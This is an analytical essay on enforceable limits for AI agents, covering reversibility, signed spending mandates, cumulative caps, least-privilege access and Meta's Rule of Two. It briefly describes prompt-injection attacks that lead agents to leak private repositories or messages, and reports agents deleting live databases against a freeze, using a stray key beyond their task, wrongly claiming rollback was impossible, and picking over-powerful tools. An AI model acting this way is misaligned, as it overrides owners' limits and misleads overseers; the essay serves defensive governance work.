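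Releasing an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model, is an extreme case of an action that can't be undone. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, point out that risks spread irreversibly once a developer releases the weights.

### Who decides what is reversible

The deployer usually makes this judgement about its own agent, and has an incentive to be optimistic. Even people without that incentive find it hard to agree. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Of the 148 tools that were rated again, 75 kept their original class and 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo. The draft had called 31 tools in the sample restorable, but the review gave only two that rating. The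 review was not an independent check, and some of the disagreement came from unclear definitions, which a company under a cap could also exploit.

A summary score would be even easier to game. Zhai and colleagues rate a task by the share of available tools that either change nothing or have an exact undo. Suppose the invoice agent has six tools: two for reading, two for editing supplier records, one for email and one for payments. The reading and editing tools qualify, so the score is 67%. If the manufacturer adds ten more tools for reading files, the score rises to 88%, but the agent can still make all the same payments.

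Safin and Balta argue that an action's reversibility depends on how the tool works and how difficult a rollback is in practice, not on who authorises the action. They are right that approval is no substitute for an undo step. If the accounts manager approves a payment to a thief, the money is just as hard to recover as if the agent had sent it alone. Zhai and colleagues similarly argue that the way to reduce the harm from mistakes is to change the tools, because a model that plans better still cannot unsend an email.

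Whether an action can be undone depends on the surrounding software as well as the action itself. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. For a payment or a deleted file, it matters just as much who notices the mistake, how soon, and whether they have the authority to fix it. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence about the particular deployment, not just a label attached to the tool.

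### Delays, staged release and tested rollback

One way to make the unit checkable is to create a period when it is easy to undo. Safin and Balta call this write staging. The agent writes a draft, and the official record changes only when someone commits the draft. Until then, anyone who finds a mistake can discard the draft.

The manufacturer could similarly have its bank hold each of the agent's payments for 24 hours. An inspector could use the bank's timestamps to check whether every payment had waited. A faster agent couldn't shorten the wait, but it would add more payments to the queue for people to review. The delay only helps if someone checks the payments, and it works best when something is likely to expose a mistake in time. For example, the company could email a supplier's old address whenever the supplier's bank details change, giving the real supplier a day to object.

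Staged release limits how far a mistake spreads before anyone can notice it. An agent that has to reformat 1,000 supplier records could change ten, wait for a clerk to check them, then change 100, and only then do the rest. An inspector could confirm the pauses from the database's log. Deferring irreversible steps, as Zhai and colleagues suggest, also leaves time to find mistakes. For example, the agent might prepare a whole batch of payments before sending any, so that an error affecting them all could be found first.

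The most direct evidence would come from drills. An outside auditor could pick some of the agent's past actions at random and ask the deployer to reverse them on a copy of the system, within the promised time and cost and without losing anyone's later work. The share of successes would estimate p. If 30 drills all succeed, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten such attempts would fail. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 100 would fail takes about 300 successes in a row.

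The auditor would also need to know which actions the deployer claims it can reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface that could provide this information. Before a rollback, the interface shows which steps the software would reverse and marks those it cannot, so that users don't assume they can undo everything. An auditor could test whether the software can reverse the first group and check that the second had been referred to a person.

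Three hundred drills would be too many for a single accounts office. A software vendor could run most of them once for all its customers, but each customer would still have to show that its own backups work and that someone on its staff is authorized to restore them.

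## Limits on how much money an agent can spend or commit

Money is the easiest of the five units to count. The manufacturer's bank records the size of every payment for its own purposes, so a regulator can check the bank statement and doesn't have to trust the manufacturer's figures. By contrast, an auditor may need hundreds of drills to find out how reliably a company can reverse its agent's payments. The bank account also has a named holder, which makes it clear who is responsible, and the bank can refuse a payment before any money moves. The main exception is cryptocurrency in a wallet whose key the agent holds, because the agent can then pay the recipient without going through a bank.

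A money limit also allows the same maximum spending when a developer releases a faster model. An agent that works ten times as fast may reach a limit of $5,000 a day sooner, but it still can't spend more than that in a day.

### How a signed spending mandate works

An agent with a company's card number can usually spend up to the card's limit. Payment companies are developing a narrower alternative called the spending mandate, a digital document that states what an agent may pay. It carries a cryptographic signature so that any later change can be detected. Google announced one such scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and later contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords.

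AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes one mode in which the user approves each final purchase and another in which the agent pays while the user is away. In the second mode, buying a pair of shoes would go roughly like this:

1. The agent turns the user's request into an "open" mandate, for example to pay up to $200 to one named shop within the next hour.
2. A screen that runs without a language model shows the user these limits. The user confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandate with the user's key. The mandate names the agent's own key, so no other agent can use it.
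3. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop signs a record of the order and its price.
4. The agent fills in a "closed" mandate with the exact price and signs it.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card, checks the closed mandate against the limits in the open one. If it complies, the provider issues a payment token for this purchase. The card network may check it too.
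6. The shop checks that the order is one the user allowed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order.

All these checks have to run in ordinary code, because AP2's design treats the agent as a potential attacker. A forged email might lead the agent to try to pay $2,000, but it can't change the $200 that the user signed. The email could still lead the agent to draft a bad mandate, which a user who has stopped reading approval prompts might sign. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign for the user, in which case the wallet has to trust the provider.

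According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a mandate can restrict the amount, the payees, the card, the dates, how often the agent may reuse the mandate, and the total it may spend. The maximum for one payment is in cents, so 20000 means $200, but the definition of the total budget doesn't mention cents and gives 1000.00 as an example, which suggests dollars. If a programmer wrote a $200 total budget as 20000, the wallet might allow $20,000.

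Mastercard has developed a companion scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how companies pass on what a user has authorised, while Verifiable Intent lets banks, card networks and shops prove that authorisation afterwards. This infrastructure is still young, and in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the FIDO Alliance's head, Andrew Shikiar, says it is unresolved how anyone would confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

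### Why the limit has to be a total

A limit on each payment does not cap an agent's total spending. Suppose the manufacturer has a second agent that buys spare parts, with a limit of $500 per payment. If it makes 40 payments in a day, it can spend $20,000 without breaking the rule. The table shows how much the agent could spend in a day under three rules.

| Rule | One agent, 40 payments | One agent, 400 payments | Five agents, 400 payments each |
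|---|---|---|---|
| $500 per payment | $20,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The same, plus $5,000 a day for each agent | $5,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| The same, plus $5,000 a day for all the company's agents together | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The company can get around the first rule by running its agent faster and the second by adding agents. An enforceable rule therefore has to limit the total over a period, summed across all the agents that act for one party. The bank would accept a new payment x only if

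S + x ≤ L

where S is what all the party's agents have paid in the past 24 hours and L is the limit. A lower limit on each payment is still useful, because it restricts what a single mistake can cost.

A limit that resets on fixed dates can let an agent spend twice the limit in quick succession. Dakota, a company that provides payment software for agents, resets its limits at the start of each calendar day, week or month. An agent with a monthly limit of $10,000 could spend $10,000 just before midnight on 31 July and another $10,000 just after. A limit over any 30 days would prevent this, but Dakota points out that it could also block a regular payment on the 15th of each month, since 15 February and 15 March are usually only 28 days apart. A company that spreads its payments evenly could keep the monthly limit and add a much lower limit over any 24 hours.

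Dakota's customers can also set a limit for each payee, which is easy to mistake for a limit on total spending. With a limit of $10,000 a month for each of three payees, the agent can spend $30,000 a month. Adding a fourth payee raises that total to $40,000, even if the limit per payee stays the same.

Replacing a mandate can also reset the count. Dakota records spending against each mandate, so customers who cancelled one and created another unknowingly gave the agent a fresh budget. Dakota now lets them amend the existing mandate instead. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 limit and the customer raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left. This fixes the accidental reset, but a deployer that wanted to evade a legal cap could still sign a second mandate. To prevent that, the cap would have to count the deployer's spending across all its mandates.

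### Who keeps the running total

Someone has to see all the payments to add them up. A contributor to AP2 pointed out on GitHub that each shop sees a mandate separately and doesn't know what the agent has spent elsewhere. *Cross-Merchant Budget Enforcement*, a proposed addition to AP2's sample code, demonstrates the problem with an agent that has a $100 budget and spends $60 at each of two shops. Each shop checks only its own records, which show no previous spending, so both accept the payment and the agent spends $120.

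AP2's current specification reduces this problem by making the credential provider check payment mandates, since a single wallet could track total spending across all shops. The problem returns if a company's agents pay through several wallets or banks. AP2 also relies on the agent to avoid double spending, which is odd because the scheme treats the agent as a potential attacker. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent should not use overlapping mandates until it hears that a purchase has failed.

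The contributor suggested three remedies. The agent could report how much of the budget is left, but then the shops would have to trust it. The mandate could carry a record that each shop signs, but this would show every shop what the customer had bought elsewhere. Or an outside service could keep the total, which protects privacy between shops but makes every payment depend on that service. The sample code takes this last approach. The first shop asks the service to reserve $60, which leaves $40, so the service refuses the second shop's request. The service checks the balance and reserves the money in one step, so two shops that ask at the same moment can't both reserve the same money.

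EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is working on a similar idea. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a shared service that could track mandates, including those with cumulative spending limits. The framework was still in development in October, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

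A separate bank account would give much the same protection today. If the manufacturer's agents can pay only from an account that holds $5,000 and has no overdraft, they can't spend more than $5,000 between them, however many shops they use. A person would have to top up the account, because an automatic top-up would remove the limit. A law could require deployers to name one such account for all their agents, so that regulators wouldn't have to combine records from several banks.

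### Splitting payments to stay under a threshold

People can evade a threshold on single transactions when nobody can see their total. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, US banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers avoided a report by making several smaller ones. A bank has to add up the transactions it knows a customer has made in one business day, but it can't include those made at other banks. In 1986 Congress made splitting transactions to avoid a report a separate crime, known as structuring.

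Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and brought $100,000 of it in cash. The casino said it would have to report the payment, then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. He bought a cashier's check for less than $10,000 at each one. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring, or splitting transactions to avoid reporting, was illegal. Congress changed the law the same year so that prosecutors no longer had to prove this.

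Prosecutors still have to show that a person meant to avoid the report. That test would be hard to apply to an agent, which might split a payment without being told to after the bank refused a larger one. A limit on the total amount avoids this problem because it applies regardless of why the agent made 40 payments instead of one.

A rule against splitting can also catch honest businesses. The US tax authority seized money from small firms that had made many deposits under $10,000, and in 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money from illegal sources or deposits meant to hide another crime. The invoice agent pays hundreds of small bills because the manufacturer receives that many. A regulator that treated this pattern as evidence of evasion would often be wrong.

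The $10,000 threshold also stayed the same for half a century, while US prices rose about sevenfold. Inflation makes a fixed money limit stricter, unlike a time limit, which becomes looser as agents get faster. Lawmakers can correct for inflation by linking the money limit to a price index.

### Knight Capital and the limit that blocked nothing

Automated trading is probably the closest precedent for a money cap on agents. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to a stock market to have controls designed to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total. The controls must also catch apparent mistakes, such as duplicate orders or orders of an abnormal price or size. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

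The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital's software ran out of control for 45 minutes. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. An old program started to run on the eighth. It had once counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped when the order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the program. With no running total, the program kept sending orders. Knight traded 397 million shares in about 4 million transactions, an average of roughly 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of individual orders would probably not have helped.

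The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, which could have helped if Knight had linked it to a control that could block orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in others. If these positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed $2 million within the first second.

Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind because of the volume of trades. While trying to fix the fault, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made them run the old program too.

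Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings, and NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases, gives the amount as $12 million. Before the accident, the firm had assessed its own controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. It had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering that the monitoring tool couldn't stop an order. An inspector of the invoice agent shouldn't rely on a written limit either, and could test whether the bank enforces it by attempting a payment one dollar over the limit.

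Knight's software also sent its orders to the market through Knight's own controls, so no other broker could refuse them. The manufacturer is better protected because its bank is a separate company, provided the limit is set in the bank's system and the agent can't change it.

### Money promised but not yet paid

The SEC also found that some of Knight's trading groups had limits on the shares they held, but these didn't count orders still waiting for a buyer or seller. An agent can create the same gap by agreeing to pay later. If the parts agent orders $300,000 of steel with 60 days to pay, no payment reaches the bank for two months. By then the manufacturer owes the money, and refusing the payment would only start a dispute with the supplier.

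The rule therefore needs another term:

S + C + x ≤ L

Here C is the total that the party's agents have promised but not yet paid, and x is a new payment or promise. When the company pays for the steel, the $300,000 moves from C to S, so it is counted only once.

Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)* describes software that subtracts scheduled payments from the budget in advance, but assigns each one to the month in which it is due. An agent with a limit of $10,000 a month could therefore schedule $120,000 for the coming year in one afternoon. The company using the agent could cancel the scheduled payments, but not necessarily the contracts behind them. A legal cap should count the full amount of a promise to pay on the day the agent makes it.

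Limits may also change while a payment is waiting. Shajari gives the example of a trading order that the software approves and queues just before the agent's limit shrinks. The software should reject the order when it leaves the queue, because the approval relied on the old limit. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker. Checking the limit again would also work for a scheduled payment, but it would come too late for a signed contract.

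An agent can make a financial commitment in an ordinary message, which the bank doesn't see and so can't count towards a spending limit. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800, including interest and fees, because a chatbot on its website had given wrong information about a discount. The manufacturer could limit its agent's commitments by telling suppliers that it honours only orders with a number from its purchasing system, which could check the total before issuing the number. For commitments with no fixed price, such as a guarantee or a subscription that charges by use, the agent would have to agree a maximum with the supplier or refer the contract to a person.

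### When the damage doesn't match the price

The amount an agent spends is only a rough guide to the harm it does. A duplicate payment that an honest supplier will refund counts as much toward a spending limit as a payment of the same size to a thief. Publishing the company's customer list costs nothing. A web address that imitates a bank's might cost $10 and help someone steal thousands. Even a full count of Knight's losses would leave out the harm to other investors, some of whom got worse prices because Knight's trades moved the market.

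A payment can also be within every limit and still be unwanted. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), someone asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway, which a $30 limit would not prevent. The shop sees a valid permission that the user granted weeks earlier, but only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. The article suggests turning each request into limits that other companies can enforce, which in this case would include a ban on purchases.

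A company also cannot set the limit very low, because its agent has to pay ordinary bills. If the manufacturer's invoices come to $120,000 on a typical day, its agent may need a limit of $150,000 to get through a busy one. That limit would stop a forged invoice for $400,000, but on a quiet day a thief could still take most of the $150,000. A much lower limit on payments to bank accounts the company has never paid before, perhaps $1,000 a day in total, would help more. A thief usually needs the money to go to a new account, whereas most genuine invoices come from suppliers the company has paid before.

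Like a ban on payments, these limits would do little to slow the handover of work to AI agents, because an agent could still do everything except submit the payment.

### Whether computing counts as spending

Agents can also run up bills for computing, which cloud companies often charge for after use. If an agent rents 100 processors at $3 an hour each and nobody switches them off for a week, the bill comes to $50,400. A spending cap meant to prevent harm should count computing rented from another company like any other purchase, and include it in the total from the moment the agent starts the machines. The machines should also have a fixed shutdown time so that their cost has a maximum.

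The cost of running the agent is better kept in a separate budget. Otherwise, a day spent reading long contracts could use up the spending limit and stop the agent from paying suppliers.

Dollars are a poor measure of computing if the aim is to slow delegation. When the price of computing halves, the same budget buys twice as much, so the limit loosens without anyone changing it. A company that owns its processors may receive no bill for each task, and it could set its internal price as low as it liked. This matters most for AI developers that do research on their own machines. A limit on the number of operations or tokens would be harder to evade through pricing.

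## Limits on which systems and data an agent can reach

A limit on access can protect a customer list by keeping the agent out of the customer database. A spending limit does not protect the list, because the agent can read or publish it without spending money.

The principle behind these limits is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", and calls this least privilege. Its main benefit is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have caused it. In the paper's example, an airline lets its boarding staff, but not its reservation staff, print a flight's passenger list, so that a police request for the list must go through the right managers.

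Companies have rarely applied the principle to their own employees task by task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that they settled for one set of permissions per role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so the software that assigns it can work out the necessary permissions each time.

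### Access for one task at a time

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Casper and Mindermann, applies the principle of least privilege, under which an agent has only the access its current task needs. Access should change as the task changes, and any extension should need explicit authorisation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes one way to do this. When an employee gives the agent a task, the company's software creates a token that records who made the request, its purpose and its limits. The agent's software then exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular system and action.

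When a new invoice arrives, the manufacturer's invoice agent might receive one credential to read that supplier's orders and another to make a single payment, both valid for 15 minutes. Neither would give it access to the customer database. The agent could reach that database only if someone granted it a new credential.

A company can make an agent's more powerful access expire sooner. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) suggests scoring permission to read as 1, to write as 3 and to administer a system as 9, then dividing a fixed time by the score. With a fixed time of 60 minutes, an agent could keep read access for an hour, write access for 20 minutes and administrator access for just under seven minutes. Expiry gives a thief less time to use a stolen credential, but an agent can leak a file in seconds, before its access expires. OpenAI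 warns that a credential may keep working after a company has stopped the agent, so the company has to cancel the credential separately.

Parkinson and colleagues show that, in ordinary practice, agents get far more access than their tasks need. A common type of access token for GitHub, a site that stores code, lets a programming agent use some 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, on any repository open to its user. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A read-only token limited to that public repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix code, which requires write access.

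An agent that runs on an employee's laptop can use whatever passwords and open sessions it finds there, which *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls ambient authority. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, removes most of this access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a sandbox where the agent sees only certain files, has limited network access and gets no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network, because an agent with free access to one could use it to escape limits on the other.

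Agents that use a web browser are harder to confine because they act with all the accounts their user is logged in to. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked an agent from going directly to a website, but it got there by searching for the site and clicking on the result. They therefore check the requests that the browser sends to websites. A click alone may not show what it will do, but the request it triggers can, such as an order to add a login key to an account. The method requires someone, preferably each website's developers, to publish a list of what the site's requests do.

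Somebody also has to decide what access each task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent has no developer to write these access rules, only a user who describes a task in ordinary language and may know nothing about security. When Meng and colleagues had language models choose rules from a prepared set, the models were right more than 94% of the time. The remaining errors matter less if the agent's role has a fixed maximum level of access, as *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) recommends. A model that misjudged an invoice task could then give the agent too much access to supplier records, but not access to payroll.

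### Drawing what an agent can reach

A list of an agent's own permissions doesn't show everything it can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" O'Hara may not have access to the file but may be able to change the list of people who do, or change who controls that list. Parkinson and colleagues likewise count whatever an agent can do through the credentials and tools it can reach.

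The manufacturer could draw this as a graph, with an arrow wherever one system contains a way into another. Suppose its invoice agent has logins for five systems. One of them, a shared folder, contains an old script with the password to the backup server, and one of the backups contains an administrator password for payroll. The company's document-signing service sends password-reset links to the mailbox that the agent reads. The graph then has five branches:

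- agent → order system
- agent → supplier database
- agent → bank
- agent → mailbox → document-signing service
- agent → shared folder → backup server → payroll

The agent can reach five systems directly and eight in total. These counts give the order system and payroll equal weight, so the table weights each system using the power scores from Parkinson and colleagues. Those scores leave out confidentiality, so reading salaries would count the same as reading a canteen menu. The table therefore multiplies each power score by an invented sensitivity score from 1 to 10.

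| System | Steps from agent | Most the agent can do | Power | Sensitivity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order system | 1 | Read | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared folder | 1 | Read | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mailbox | 1 | Write | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Supplier database | 1 | Write | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Bank | 1 | Write | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Backup server | 2 | Read | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Document-signing service | 2 | Write | 3 | 5 | 15 |
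| Payroll | 3 | Administer | 9 | 10 | 90 |

The five direct systems have a total weight of 54, and all eight have a weight of 164. The stored passwords and reset links triple the agent's weighted reach, although they add only three systems. Taking away the order system would lower the total by 1, while deleting the old script would cut off both the backup server and payroll and lower it by 95. A count of individual permissions would mislead even more than a count of systems, because permission to read 500 price lists could count as 500 and full control of payroll as one.

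Safin and Balta offer a simpler measure with five levels, from a model that only works with text it receives to an agent that makes changes that are hard to undo. The invoice agent is already at the top level because it makes payments, so gaining access to payroll would not change its level. Safin and Balta also count a tool or data source only if it helps with the task at hand. That makes sense for designing an agent, but a cap based on that count would leave out payroll, which is the access the invoice agent shouldn't have.

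The weights are judgements too. Parkinson and colleagues say that their scores are neither probabilities nor estimates of loss. A deployer that chose its own weights could give payroll a sensitivity of 1, so a regulator would have to publish standard weights for common types of system. It could start from the way GitHub and Amazon's cloud service already classify permissions by what they allow.

A graph can also be incomplete, for example because someone may save another password in the shared folder after it is drawn. Many agents reach other systems through tool servers, which are programs that make those systems available as tools. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that these servers often reuse one authorisation without checking who is making the request. Another agent connected to the same server could then use the invoice agent's access without appearing in the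 graph.

### Access through other agents

Suppose the manufacturer moves the bank login to a separate payment agent, which pays each supplier at the account listed in the supplier database. The invoice agent can no longer make payments, but it can still redirect them by editing the database.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a graph that includes such influence. It has an arrow from one agent to another if the two can communicate, or if the first can write to something the second reads, provided that the connection scores above a threshold. The score for a pair of systems is:

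d = F × 2<sup>−(2D + 1)</sup>

F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive the two systems are. D is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both systems, with 0 for the whole company and 1 for a department. Two systems in different departments score between 0.5 and 1, while two in the same department score at most 0.25. The score for two agents is the highest score among the relevant pairs of systems.

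One of Parisel's options is to set the threshold at 0.5, where connections start to cross departments. If the invoice agent and the payment agent use only finance systems, the graph would then have no arrow between them, even though one can make the other pay a thief. Parisel leaves interactions at a shared system to ordinary access controls. A legal cap would also have to cover these interactions, because fraud can happen within one department.

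### Dangerous combinations

Some kinds of access are dangerous mainly in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions that the agent then follows. The rule allows an unsupervised agent no more than two of these three properties in a session:

- it processes input from untrusted sources;
- it can access private data or sensitive systems;
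- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to collect the user's private messages and send them to an attacker. The attack fails if any one of the three properties is missing. If the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, the instruction never reaches it. If it has no access to private data, it has no private messages to send. If a person has to approve messages to new recipients, that person can stop the leak, assuming they read what they approve. Someone reviewing the assistant's permissions one at a time could reasonably approve all three.

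The invoice agent has all three properties, because it reads email from strangers, can edit supplier records and can make payments. The manufacturer could divide the work between two agents. One would read the emails and fill in a form with the supplier's number, the amount and the bank account. The other would check the form against the order and pay, without ever seeing the emails. If the form accepts only numbers, instructions hidden in an email can't reach the agent that pays. But the form would still accept a thief's account number, so the manufacturer also needs a separate check on changes of bank details.

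Researchers disagree about whether a property should still count after the agent loses it. Parkinson and colleagues count it until the session ends, because an agent that has read private data still has it in its working context. In their illustrative simulation, a hijacked programming agent gains read access to eight private repositories and tries to publish their contents. The software blocks the attempt, and blocks another about 15 minutes after the agent loses its read access.

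Meta is more lenient and would let an agent browse the web, then open private data after losing its ability to communicate. The stricter rule would forbid this because the agent was once able to communicate. Meta seems to be right, provided that communication stays blocked for the rest of the session. Although the agent retains what it read on the web, it can no longer send the private data to anyone.

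Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. For example, an invoice agent that reads only trusted email could still pay the same bill twice.

### Recommendations that nobody can yet enforce

Casper and Mindermann call least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus on managing agents' risks. They cite similar recommendations from public bodies in Singapore, the United States and China, and from companies such as OpenAI and Google. They also say least privilege is "not yet an enforceable regulation".

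China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology advises deployers to give agents only the access a task needs and never administrator privileges. A Chinese industry alliance's guide to agents like OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can install, also recommends reviewing permissions periodically. Huawei Cloud warns that if OpenClaw runs directly on a computer without isolation, an attacker who takes over the agent controls the whole machine. The developers of open-source software can't prevent people from installing it this way, so Casper and Mindermann want governance frameworks to examine deployers as closely as developers.

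The ban on administrator privileges would be easier to enforce than least privilege, because the least access an agent needs depends on its job. A manufacturer that described the job as "run the accounts department" could justify access to nearly every financial system. A legal cap would therefore need some limits that apply whatever the job, such as bans on administrator privileges and on unsupervised agents with all three of Meta's properties.

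### How much unnecessary access agents have

Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports on a 2026 survey by Teleport, a company that sells access controls, in which 70% of respondents said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. Organisations that gave AI too much access had an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those that applied least privilege. Other causes may explain part of the difference, since companies that grant broad access may also use AI for more, or riskier, work.

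In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 74% of respondents said agents often receive more access than necessary, and 52% said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems. Alger (2026), in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, reports that 94% of respondents to a separate vendor survey were confident about their agents' access. If that figure and the 33% in the title are both accurate, much of the confidence is misplaced. But these surveys rely on companies' own reports, and none compared the access agents had with the access they used.

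Direct measurements mostly concern software related to agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) found 1,438 tool servers that used network functions and 1,237 that used system resources, typically with little or no isolation from the user's computer. Many of these servers may need such functions, so the counts don't measure how much of their access is unnecessary.

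Agents also use powerful tools when they don't have to. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones. Any of the six tools could complete the task, although the low-privilege ones sometimes returned temporary errors. Six models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. The best models did so in under 10%, but even they were more likely to do so after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. An invoice agent with an administrator password it doesn't need might use it because the supplier database is briefly unavailable.

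Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) repeated the 544 tasks with eight models and found that this information reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. The paper recommends providing it in addition to enforced limits. Withholding a password prevents the agent from misusing it, regardless of how the agent reacts to an error.

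### Checking access before an agent starts

An inspector can test an access limit before the agent does any work, by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to open a system that should be off limits, such as payroll. The limit then works without anyone having to be watching at the right moment, and it still blocks the same systems and data when the developer releases a faster model. Responsibility is also fairly clear, because someone has to issue each credential.

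The test is less informative if the agent uses a person's account, which the Cloud Security Alliance found that 31% of organisations allow. If the invoice agent logs in as the accounts manager, it has all the access the manager has collected over the years, and an inspector can't easily tell which of it the agent is meant to have. A rule could require every agent to have its own account, but access tends to grow even then. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of security threats to tool servers, describes how new features request more permissions and nobody removes them when the features disappear. An inspector would have to repeat the test regularly and without warning, because a deployer could pass it and then restore the old access.

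Deployers may do this without meaning to evade anything. A columnist in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, explains that when a company wants to release something quickly, broad privileges are easier to grant than task-limited ones. The software doesn't always help, either. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared 21 research papers and open-source systems with five commercial agents and found that much of what researchers had proposed was nearly absent from the commercial products.

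An agent can also do harm with exactly the access it needs. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and renews it to keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a new contract. The fraud with forged bank details also works with narrow access, because it involves only the mailbox, the supplier database and the bank.

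An access limit can make the worst possible outcome less severe. OpenAI calls that outcome the maximum completed effect, the most consequential thing an agent can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. With the old script in the shared folder, the invoice agent could change every salary in the company. Without the script, the worst outcome is probably a fraudulent payment, and a limit set at the bank can restrict its size.

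An access limit slows the handover of work from people to agents only if it blocks access to something the job requires. The manufacturer's clerks do all their invoice work in five systems, so an agent with access to only those five could still replace all of them.

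## Which limits would have stopped recorded failures

Several failures are now documented in enough detail to check whether limits on time, actions, reversibility, money or access would have stopped them. A useful limit would have stopped the agent in time while still allowing ordinary work.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 a programming agent made by Replit deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a freeze that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data.

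The freeze was a limit on kinds of action, and it failed because the software didn't enforce it. Enforcing it wouldn't have hindered ordinary work, since nobody should be changing live data during a freeze. Replit now automatically separates development databases from live ones. This access limit would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had ignored every instruction. A reversibility limit might have allowed the deletion, because the data turned out to be recoverable.

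PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how Cursor's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem while working in a test environment. The agent found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. Some rental firms then had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars.

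A time limit would have stopped the volume deletion only if it were shorter than nine seconds, and a limit that short would interrupt most ordinary turns in Claude Code. A step budget would have done little better, because the deletion itself was a single call. A spending limit would not have applied, because deleting a volume costs nothing.

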